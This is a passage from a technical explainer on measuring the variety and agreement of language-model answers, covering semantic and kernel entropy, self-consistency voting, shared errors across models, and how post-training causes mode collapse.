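*Kernel Language Entropy* (2024) also uses graded similarity. It converts the pairwise similarities into a matrix called a kernel, scaled so that its eigenvalues add up to one, and calculates the entropy of those eigenvalues, which take the place of cluster shares. In a simplified version with a similarity of 1 within clusters and 0 between them, the eigenvalues for the composer example are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is again 0.90 nats. If Prague and Brno count as half similar, the entropy falls to about 0.85, and if they count as identical, it falls to 0.67. The kernel allows for partial agreement, but someone still has to choose how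 to score it.

### How the tool decides the result

Each row of this table applies a different grouping rule to the same set of the composer's answers. The effective numbers are plug-in estimates.

| Grouping rule | Clusters | Agreement rate | Entropy (nats) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text | 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 30% | 1.83 | 5.6 |
| "Vienna, Austria" kept separate from Vienna | 5, 3, 1, 1 | 50% | 1.17 | 2.8 |
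| City | 6, 3, 1 | 60% | 0.90 | 2.2 |
| Country | 6, 4 | 60% | 0.67 | 1.9 |

Each rule could suit some purpose, so the tester should choose one before looking at the results.

Mutual entailment can be too strict when answers differ in detail. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers were 1998 and others were 1 October 1998. Only the full date entails the other answer, so the algorithm put them in separate clusters and wrongly classed the model as uncertain. A tester can avoid this by asking for a fixed format, such as the year, or by extracting a short answer from each response before clustering, as Pishehvar and colleagues did.

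Classifiers also make plain mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 generated answers by hand and found their entailment method 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% on CoQA, where the model answers from a supporting passage. If each of the composer's 12 comparisons had an independent 7.3% chance of error, about 60% of sets of 12 would contain at least one mistake. Reading a few dozen clusters would show whether the mistakes mostly split matching answers or merge different ones.

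Embedding methods have a similar problem with their settings. *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (Sankalpana, Vipulanandan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the entailment classifier in the kernel method with embeddings. It scores the similarity of two answers as exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between their embeddings and the bandwidth σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. Two embeddings of length one with a cosine similarity of 0.9 score 0.82 at a bandwidth of 0.7 and 0.00005 at a bandwidth of 0.1, so the same pair can count as nearly identical or as unrelated depending on the bandwidth.

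Sankalpana and colleagues tried bandwidths from 0.1 to 0.7 and found that 0.1 was consistently best at separating right answers from wrong ones. Wider bandwidths blurred different answers together. Since 0.1 was the smallest value they tried, an even smaller one might have worked better. They note that there is no established way to choose the bandwidth for a new subject.

Long answers that differ in a single fact are hard for every method that compares whole texts. If two 200-word biographies are identical except for the year of birth, their word overlap is almost perfect and their embeddings are probably very close. An entailment test should classify them as different, but it should do the same for two biographies that disagree on everything, so it doesn't measure how much the answers differ.

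Testers can measure how much two responses differ by comparing their individual claims. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) splits each response into claims and divides the number of claims the two responses share by the number that appear in either. Two responses with ten claims each, nine of them shared, score 9/11, or 0.82. The score doesn't show whether the claims that differ are trivial details or the dose of a drug, so the tester should also look at each disagreement.

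Farquhar and colleagues measured semantic entropy in GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. They extracted 150 claims from the biographies and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. They used questions instead of regenerating each sentence because one new sentence might be about the person's family and the next about their profession. For each question, they drew three new answers and calculated the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. They then averaged the entropy over the questions for each claim.

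### Coverage and quality

A tester who has a complete list of valid answers can measure coverage, the share of the list that appears at least once in the samples. Suppose the prompt is "Name one Spanish-speaking country", the list has 20 countries, and ten samples give Spain six times, Mexico three times and Peru once. Coverage is 3/20, or 15%. An 8-1-1 split would also give 15%, because coverage ignores how often each answer appears.

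Coverage depends heavily on the number of samples. Ten samples can cover at most half of a 20-country list. A model that chose each country with equal probability would cover only about 40% on average, so 40% is a fairer benchmark than 100%. Ten samples are far too few for some lists. McCabe and colleagues built a set of 131 questions with many acceptable answers, up to 722 for one question.

Apart from coverage, none of these measures depends on the quality of the answers. Ten strings of random words would have the maximum entropy and almost no repeated phrases. Less extreme cases are easier to miss. Suppose a second model answers the same prompt with Spain four times, Brazil twice, Portugal twice, Italy once and Haiti once. Its effective number of answers is 5.6 by the unbiased estimate, compared with 2.5 for the first model. But only its four Spain answers are valid, whereas all ten of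 the first model's answers were valid and included three different countries.

Changing the temperature can mislead in the same way. Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, a family of open models from 2022, on TriviaQA at several temperatures. Higher temperatures made the answers more diverse, as measured by one minus the average ROUGE-L, but also less accurate, so someone who looked only at diversity would have chosen the highest temperature.

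The tester should report the share of valid answers alongside the spread, and calculate the spread both among the valid answers and among all answers. Jokes and stories aren't strictly valid or invalid, so the tester can set a quality threshold instead and report how many different jokes or stories pass it, out of a stated number of samples.

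## Agreement between samples as a sign that an answer is right

A factual question usually has one right answer and many possible wrong ones. A model that has learned the answer should keep giving it, while a model that is guessing should give different answers. So if ten samples agree, the model probably isn't guessing.

Suppose a model has learned half of a long list of birthdays and always gives those correctly. For the rest, it picks a day of the year at random. Two samples always match on a birthday it has learned, but on one it hasn't, they match only once in 365 tries. When two samples match, the date is right 99.7% of the time, even though a single answer is right only about half the time.

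This argument assumes that wrong answers vary from sample to sample. Suppose instead that the model has learned the right date for 50% of the birthdays and a wrong date for 5%, which it repeats every time, and that it guesses on the other 45%. When two samples match, the date is right about 91% of the time, and the same is true when ten match. More matching samples make it less likely that the model is guessing, but they don't show whether the date it learned is correct.

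### How widely wrong answers scatter

In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested the assumption by calculating the collision probability of the wrong answers alone, which is the chance that two of them match. The tests used eight samples per problem, and the models included two Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters.

AIME is a US mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. With the models' reasoning mode off, two wrong answers to an AIME problem matched 14% of the time for the smaller model and 10% for the larger. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, two wrong answers to a question matched 65% of the time for the smaller model and 61% for the larger. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the three wrong options, they would match 33% of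 the time, so the short list of options explains only part of the agreement.

Turning on reasoning mode raised the collision probability for both models on all five benchmarks. It rose to 26% and 19% on AIME, and to 77% and 74% on GPQA Diamond. Assuming that errors are scattered is therefore much safer for numerical answers than for multiple choice, and less safe when a model reasons first.

### Voting and error detection

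In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency voting, a method that treats agreement between samples as a sign that an answer is right. It samples several chains of reasoning for one question and returns the most common final answer. If six chains out of ten end in 42 and the other four each end in a different number, the method returns 42.

Voting usually raises average accuracy, though the gain depends on the room for improvement. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Althoubi found that going from one sample to eight added 3.5 percentage points for models without reasoning and 1.1 points for models with it. The reasoning models started at about 95%, and both groups achieved about a quarter of their possible improvement. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, drew 128 samples per question from a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B,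 and split them into 16 groups of eight. The vote across all the groups was right on 40.7% of questions, compared with 35.8% for the best single group.

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, uses agreement to look for errors rather than to choose an answer. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) describe in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* how the software takes one response at temperature zero, draws several more at a high temperature, and measures how consistent the first is with the others. The other samples should repeat a true statement, but they are likely to contradict an invented one.

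Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, groups the sampled answers by meaning and scores the whole set by how widely it spreads across the groups. It therefore gives one score per question, whereas SelfCheckGPT can give different scores to two answers to the same question.

### How the methods compare now

Wang and Zhang tested 24 methods that need only a model's outputs, including SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. The open-ended questions came from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and CoQA, with 500 from each. Most methods based on repeated sampling used five samples, and GPT-5.1 judged whether the answers were right.

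The table shows the average AUROC of some of the methods over the 12 combinations of model and question set. In VPD, short for verbalized probability distribution, the model gives several candidate answers in one response, with a probability for each.

| Method | What the score uses | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| VPD, five samples | Stated probabilities, averaged over the samples | 0.83 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Support for the answer from the other samples | 0.78 |
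| Kernel language entropy | Graded similarity between samples | 0.78 |
| VPD, one response | Stated probabilities | 0.77 |
| Semantic entropy | Spread over semantic clusters | 0.76 |
| One stated confidence | A confidence figure given after reasoning | 0.72 |

All 11 methods based on comparing samples had an average AUROC between 0.76 and 0.78, so the choice among them made little difference. At 0.78, a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one 22% of the time. The best methods overall combined repeated answers with the model's stated confidence. SteerConf had the highest average AUROC. It asks the model the question under instructions ranging from very cautious to very confident, and checks whether the answers and stated confidence stay the same. VPD did about as well with a single call as semantic entropy did with five samples.

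The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 for Qwen3-30B but only 0.71 for GPT-5-mini. Wang and Zhang suggest that GPT-5-mini may word the same answer in more ways, which makes matching answers harder to recognise. Some figures are also based on few errors. GPT-5-mini got about 95% of the CoQA questions right, leaving roughly 25 wrong answers to detect. Five samples is also a small number, and in a separate test on Qwen3-4B, the sampling methods' AUROC generally rose with more samples.

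### High agreement on hard questions

For a graduate computer science assignment, 53 people asked models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family questions from GPQA Diamond and AIME, repeating each question 50 times at temperature 1. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed the resulting 265,000 samples and compared the agreement rate on each question with whether the most common answer was right.

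The rank correlation between agreement and correctness was positive for all 12 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but it ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. A rank correlation of 0 means that answers with more agreement don't tend to be right more often. The maximum is usually below 1 because an answer can only be right or wrong. If half the answers are right and no two questions have the same agreement rate, the maximum is about 0.87.

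| Model | Average agreement, GPQA | Most common answer right, GPQA | Correlation, GPQA | Correlation, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 79% | 58% | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 0.20 | 0.31 |

GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, had the highest agreement on GPQA Diamond but was no more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini. Its agreement rate was at least 80% in 77% of the results, and in 48% of those the most common answer was wrong (95% interval 40% to 56%). The most common answer was wrong in 52% of all its results, so high agreement made it only slightly more likely to be right. Calculating from these figures, it was wrong about 65% of the time when agreement was lower. Step-by-step reasoning made agreement more useful for GPT-4.1 mini, whose most common answer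 was wrong 42% of the time overall but 28% of the time at high agreement.

The data from the course assignment is weak because the participants wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded which version of each model they used or when. Ding repeated the comparison between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini with recorded versions, using 48 GPQA questions and 20 samples for each. Both models were right on 48% of the questions, but GPT-4.1 again had the higher agreement, 89% compared with 82%. The correlations were 0.35 for GPT-4.1 and 0.41 for mini, a gap that could easily be due to chance with so few questions. The evidence that GPT-4.1 repeats itself more without being more accurate is therefore stronger than the evidence that its agreement is less informative.

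GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and is not a reasoning model. Ding also ran a smaller check on three Claude models, with ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions and no control over temperature. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 94% agreement, and 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was also slightly more accurate overall (63% to 58%), a difference of only two or three questions.

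Some of the agreement on multiple-choice questions comes from the order of the options. Ding put 48 GPQA questions to two models in their original order and in two shuffled orders, with 50 samples each time. GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer was right on 50% of questions in the original order and 29% after shuffling, while GPT-4.1's fell from 46% to 39%. The 95% intervals for mini's two figures overlap, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But mini's most common answer had the same content across orders on only 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Both models chose D about 15% of the time, whichever option was in that position, compared with the 25% expected from an even choice. If the order stays fixed, every sample has the same bias towards certain positions, so the samples can agree for a reason unrelated to the question.

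### When voting makes an answer less likely to be right

Voting helps when the right answer is the model's most likely answer and hurts when it isn't. In the simplest case, a model gives only two answers to a question, and each sample is right with probability p. The number of right answers in n samples then follows a binomial distribution. For odd n, the vote is right with probability

Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

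where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n.

| Number of samples | Vote is right if p = 60% | Vote is right if p = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 51 | 93% | 7% |

In the last column, the chance of getting the right answer falls from 40% with one sample to 7% with a vote of 51 samples. The extra samples make the vote more certain to pick the model's most likely answer, which is wrong.

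When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote among samples even if its probability is much less than half. Suppose a single sample is right 30% of the time. If seven wrong answers have 10% each, the right answer will almost always win a large enough vote. If one wrong answer has 40%, the right answer will almost always lose a large vote. The effect of voting therefore depends on how the errors are spread.

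Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting lowers accuracy across all 198 GPQA Diamond questions. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each question at least 64 times at temperature 0.7. For each question, Bahuguna compared the expected accuracy of a single sample with that of a 64-sample vote. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

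Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. The average can rise even though voting lowers accuracy on some questions, because accuracy on a question can fall by no more than its starting value. If a single sample has a 10% chance of being right, voting can lower accuracy by at most 10 points, but if the chance is 60%, voting can raise it by up to 40. The percentages of harmed questions count every drop, however small, so they measure how common the harm is but not how large.

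These results also come from small models on a test designed to be difficult. Llama's single answers were barely more accurate than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. When a model is that close to guessing, its most likely answer will be wrong on most questions, and voting on those questions makes the right answer even less likely to be chosen.

Agreement between samples poorly predicted which questions voting would harm. Qwen's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time when at least 75% of samples agreed, 27.7% when agreement was between 50% and 75%, and 33.9% when it was lower. Llama's accuracy in the same three groups was 28.6%, 33.3% and 30.4%, so it didn't rise with agreement, although the group with the highest agreement had only 35 questions.

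Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. Bahuguna tried a rule that draws eight samples, accepts their most common answer if at least 75% agree, and otherwise takes a vote of 64 samples. The rule used an average of 40 samples per question for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and its accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of always using 64. Ding simulated a similar rule, which matched the error rate of a fixed 50 samples while using 60% fewer. When early samples agree strongly, more samples will probably give the same answer, whether that answer is right or wrong.

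Using agreement to choose between models worked less well. Ding simulated a system that passes questions with low agreement to a more expensive model. The system's accuracy was 36% at best, compared with 40% from using GPT-4.1 mini for every question. Passing questions on didn't help because the most expensive model, GPT-4.1, was no more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini on these questions.

### Agreement between different models

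A second model can expose a mistake that the first repeats in every sample, unless the second makes it too. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, an answer they share is right 98% of the time. If their errors are correlated, so that both are wrong on 12% of the questions instead of 4% and choose the same wrong option in 70% of those cases, a shared answer is right only 90% of the time.

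Ding compared GPT-4.1 with the Claude models on 46 GPQA questions and found many shared errors. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, or 71%. The models' preferences for particular letters would explain a rate of 38%. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 questions they both missed. With Claude Opus 4.7 it was 6 of 12, which could be chance.

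GPT-4.1 gave the same answer as any one Claude model on at most 29 of the 46 questions (63%). It shared ten wrong answers with Sonnet and ten with Haiku, so at least a third of its agreements with each were on a wrong answer. Some of these answers may be right and the answer key wrong. All four models were marked wrong on six of the questions, including one where they all chose D and the key gives B.

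More accurate models also share errors. Bahuguna describes tests in which Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 financial questions that both models usually answered correctly. Both were consistently wrong on 3.5 times as many questions as would be expected if their errors were independent.

Xue and colleagues, cited by Wang and Zhang, found that comparing a model's answer with another model's helped to detect errors, even when the other model was weaker. The comparison is most useful if each model answers before seeing the other's response. Wang and Zhang suggest that when several agents discuss a question, a correct minority may switch to the majority's answer.

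Giving every model an equal vote can also be less accurate than relying on the best one. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), the majority verdict of a panel of judge models was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 87.2% for the best judge alone. On a panel with an odd number of members, changing one vote can alter the verdict only if the majority leads by a single vote, such as three to two. A tester who can check only a few individual votes should therefore choose them from those cases.

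### Where agreement works best

Agreement is most informative when many different wrong answers are possible and the model's samples differ on some questions. In Ding's tests, the correlation between agreement and correctness was between 0.31 and 0.59 on AIME, which has a thousand possible answers, but between 0.20 and 0.38 on GPQA Diamond. Wang and Zhang similarly found that semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.76 on open-ended questions but 0.69 on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, although the popular myths in that benchmark may explain some of the difference. Two methods that make the model consider each option in turn averaged 0.86 on the multiple-choice version.

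Agreement between samples can still be useful when a model's accuracy is low. Datta and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT, semantic entropy and a detector that reads a model's internal activity on questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The four models were much less accurate in the languages with less training text, but the detectors' performance often fell several times less than the models' accuracy. A model that doesn't know a fact in Bengali may still give answers that disagree with each other, and that disagreement is a warning even when most of the answers are wrong. The detector based on internal activity did better than the two sampling methods, but it needs access to the model's internals, which most commercial services don't provide.

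## How post-training narrows a model's answers

A base model usually gives more varied answers than the assistant its developers make from it. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) drew 16 responses per prompt from 13 versions of Olmo 3, an openly available model. On story-writing prompts, the base model's 16 stories were about as varied as 6.9 completely different ones, compared with about 2.6 for two fully post-trained versions. A language model acting as judge still preferred the post-trained stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

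### History of the term

The term "mode collapse" comes from research on generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Mode collapse occurs when the first network produces only a few kinds of image that the second classifies as real. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, notes that researchers use the term more loosely for language models, applying it to many ways of losing variety.

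In November 2022 a researcher who writes as Janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, applied the term to language models in *Mysteries of mode collapse*. The post compared two OpenAI models: davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-002, which had been further trained to follow instructions. At temperature 1, text-davinci-002 replied to "Are bugs real?" with nearly the same text every time, saying that the question has no single answer. Many of its tokens had a probability above 99%. When Janus asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight peak at 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97.

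Raising the temperature did not restore the variety. At 1.4 the answers about bugs hardly changed, and at 1.9 they broke down into nonsense without first becoming more varied. Janus also rewrote parts of a response and let the model continue. The new text often returned to the original ending, sometimes word for word. Janus found nothing similar in the base model, even at low temperatures.

Janus originally blamed RLHF, including in the post's title, but OpenAI had not used RLHF to train text-davinci-002. Janus corrected the mistake in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. A commenter there pointed to OpenAI's description of the method, which was supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples and on model outputs that people had rated 7 out of 7. Some of those outputs may have come from models trained with RLHF, so RLHF could still have had an indirect effect.

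A later Conjecture post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested text-davinci-003, for which OpenAI did use RLHF, and did not find the same preference for 97. The post used a handful of prompts and mostly measured the entropy of a single number. One commenter objected that entropy measured one token at a time might not show when a model's stories vary from word to word but all end in a wedding party. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* also separates variety in the next token from variety in whole responses, and reports that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affect the two differently.

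Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) provided more systematic evidence in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* by comparing models after each stage of training. In summarization, RLHF made responses more alike, both for a single prompt and across different prompts. But they found no meaningful difference in diversity for instruction following, as Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. How much RLHF narrows a model's answers therefore depends on the task.

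### Repetition within and between models

*Artificial Hivemind* collected 26,070 open-ended queries from real conversations with chatbots and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them. Each model answered each query 50 times at temperature 1 and a top-p of 0.9. The sentence similarity between a model's responses to the same query, averaged over all pairs, was above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

Different models also gave similar answers, with an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, used several of the same phrases in their descriptions of phone cases.

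*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used responses shared by the original researchers to examine how much of this similarity comes simply from answering the same prompt. Responses to unrelated prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11. Responses that expressed different ideas but answered the same prompt had a median of 0.70 to 0.72, because they shared a topic, language and style.

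A similarity of 0.8 is therefore weaker evidence of repetition than it seems. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas exceeded it, depending on how Schaeffer and colleagues identified the ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, 61% of same-prompt pairs exceeded it, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. That share is two to three times as large, so shared topic and style explain only part of the similarity.

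The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. The researchers plotted 50 responses from each of 25 models and saw two main groups, a large one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models and used a language model to record what each response compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses and the weaver in 13.6%, and some responses offered several metaphors. In 2,150 of the original study's responses, the shares were 90.2% and 3.3%. The models used one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, rather than falling into two main groups.

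Time also drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so it makes the problem look worse than a typical topic would. Nobody has shown that people would give more varied answers to this prompt. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, and a model might use the comparison often because people do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that most came from language models.

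Repetition is easier to measure in character names than in ideas. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages, using an ordinary prompt and seven methods intended to make the names more varied. With the ordinary prompt, two characters picked at random from a model's stories had the same first name 7.3% of the time on average, about as often as if the names had been drawn at random from 14 equally likely ones. Elara and Elias were among the most common names. When the models were given a list of names to avoid, they mostly repeated other names instead, and the share of names that appear in civil registries fell by more than half.

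### Typicality bias

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that a model's mode collapse comes partly from the preferences of the people who rate its answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to prefer familiar, easily processed material. If raters favour the more conventional of two equally good jokes, preference optimization will teach the model to favour it too.

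Zhang and colleagues express this as a reward with two main parts:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α ln p₀(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the true quality of response y as an answer to prompt x, and p₀ is the probability the base model assigns to y, a proxy for how typical the text is. The weight α measures how strongly raters prefer typical text. The noise term ε(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it does not affect which response raters prefer.

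RLHF looks for the distribution p that earns the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(p ‖ p₀)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of ln(p/p₀) over responses drawn from p. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to the starting model, which Zhang and colleagues take to be the base model.

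At the best distribution, p*, moving a little probability from one response to another brings no gain. This means that r − β ln(p*/p₀) must have the same value for every response, and solving for p* gives

p*(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the values still need rescaling to add up to one. Putting the two-part reward into this formula turns the typicality term into an extra power of p₀:

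p*(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The factor containing r_true is the same for equally good responses, so it cancels out and their relative probabilities depend only on the base model's distribution raised to the power γ. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which favours responses that were already common. This is like lowering the temperature to 1/γ, except that it applies to whole responses instead of single tokens.

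Suppose a base model tells three equally good jokes with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Raising these to the power γ = 2 gives relative weights of 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which rescale to about 66%, 24% and 11%.

| γ | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C | Chance that two samples match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base model) | 50% | 30% | 20% | 38% |
| 2 (α equals β) | 66% | 24% | 11% | 50% |
| 5 (α is four times β) | 92% | 7% | 1% | 85% |

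The same process could make different models alike. If two companies start from base models with similar distributions and train them on ratings with the same bias, both will end up favouring joke A. At γ = 5, a joke from one model would match a joke from the other 85% of the time.

### Testing the typicality account

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in real ratings using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, the response with the higher likelihood under a base model also tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated α was 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B's base model and 0.65 using GLM 4.5's, each plus or minus 0.07.

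This is good evidence of a correlation, but the correlation has more than one possible explanation. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, organization or completeness. If clearer text also tends to be more likely under a base model, the raters may have been rewarding clarity instead of familiarity. The comparison also involved no training, so it could not show how much of a model's collapse the bias causes. A direct test would be to train one model on ordinary ratings and another on ratings with the bias removed.

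The estimates of α also can't go straight into the formula for γ, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, while the test used the average per token. If helpfulness rises by 0.57 for each unit of the per-token average, then in a 100-token response it rises by only 0.0057 for each unit of the total. If β is 0.1, putting 0.57 into the formula gives a γ of 6.7, which would shift the three jokes to about 97%, 3% and 0.2%. The adjusted figure gives a γ of 1.06, which would leave them almost unchanged at 51%, 30% and 19%. The HelpSteer result therefore supports the direction of the effect but provides little evidence of its size.

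Typicality bias does not easily explain names such as Elara. Raising probabilities to a power makes common answers more common at the expense of rare ones, so it should favour names that are already common in human writing. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite earlier work which found that models' favourite names appear orders of magnitude more often in their output than in human text. Typicality bias could produce this only if the base model already preferred those names for the kind of story in the prompt. Otherwise, something else in training must have made them more likely.

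### Other causes

Preference optimization can narrow a model's answers even if raters have no bias towards typical text. With α at zero, the optimal distribution is proportional to p₀ × exp(r_true/β), so small differences in reward can still change the probabilities a lot when β is small. Suppose a base model is equally likely to produce either of two jokes, and the reward model, which scores responses during RLHF, gives them 1.2 and 1.0. If β is 0.1, the trained model produces the higher-scoring joke 88% of the time, compared with 55% if β is 1.

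The Conjecture post on text-davinci-003 argued that the KL penalty should prevent collapse by keeping the trained model close to the base model. The example shows that whether it does depends on how large β is relative to the differences in reward. Skobelev and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by GX-Chen and colleagues, who found that common choices of reward and penalty lead to concentrated distributions even when training works perfectly.

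Reward models may well give different scores to equally good responses. *Artificial Hivemind* compared six reward models' scores for 750 responses with people's average ratings, using 25 raters per response. The correlation was lower among responses that people had rated about equally. Some of this drop is expected, because correlations tend to weaken when responses differ less in quality. But if training uses these scores, even random score differences between equally good responses can determine which ones the language model repeats.

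Supervised fine-tuning narrows a model when its example responses are narrow. Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe how Hamilton and Mimno traced one openly available model's habit of writing about lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. This could explain why models favour some names and subjects that were not especially common in ordinary text. A model can learn these habits from a few thousand examples, particularly if another language model wrote them.

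The format of the conversation may also contribute. Chat systems wrap each message in a template, a set of fixed markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. Zhang and colleagues cite *The Price of Format* (2025) for evidence that these templates reduce variety. Janus had seen something similar with text-davinci-002, whose random numbers were fairly evenly spread when the prompt looked like a Python program generating them, but much less so when Janus put the same code into a chat.

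### The stage that narrows the answers

Karouzos and colleagues wanted to find out which stage of post-training removes the most variety. They used Olmo 3 because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage. Two versions, Think and Instruct, went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning in the same order but with different data. Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Instruct answers directly. A third version, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

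The table gives the change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity. The researchers measured diversity as the average difference between sentence embeddings over 15 tasks, leaving out the Think version's reasoning.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
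| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct ended up with similar diversity but lost it at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the training data. Think's supervised examples came from only two other models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because Instruct's supervised training started from the already narrowed Think model. That training restored some of the lost diversity, which suggests that broader examples can partly reverse the narrowing.

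The small loss in RL-Zero shows that reinforcement learning does not have to narrow a model much. RL-Zero was also a weaker assistant in some respects. Its stories beat the base model's only about half the time. On school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, its variants were right on 49% to 61% of single tries, compared with 93% for Think.

In other model families, preference optimization causes most of the loss of diversity. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and direct preference optimization (DPO) reduced it. The stage responsible differs between models, so a developer who wants to preserve variety has to measure it after each stage.

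The answers lost variety mainly in meaning. On the story prompts, semantic diversity fell from 0.54 for the base model to 0.20 for Think, while a measure of varied word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Switching off Think's written reasoning did not restore the variety on most tasks, although variety rose slightly for stories. The narrowing therefore came from what the model had learned rather than from reasoning before answering.

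Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, which are not worth keeping. To exclude these, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among correct responses alone. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format, 83% of the loss remained. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, 38% remained, so most of the lost variety there came from having fewer wrong programs. Post-training can also narrow a model's answers to a wrong one, which removes the disagreement between samples that would have warned of the error.

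### Too narrow or too varied

An answer distribution can only be too narrow in comparison with some target. Skobelev and colleagues make the target explicit with the collision ratio:

R = C(q) / C(p)

C is the collision probability, q is the model's distribution and p is the target distribution, such as that of people's answers to a survey question. A ratio of 1 means that the model's answers match each other as often as people's do. A ratio above 1 means the model is too narrow, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied.

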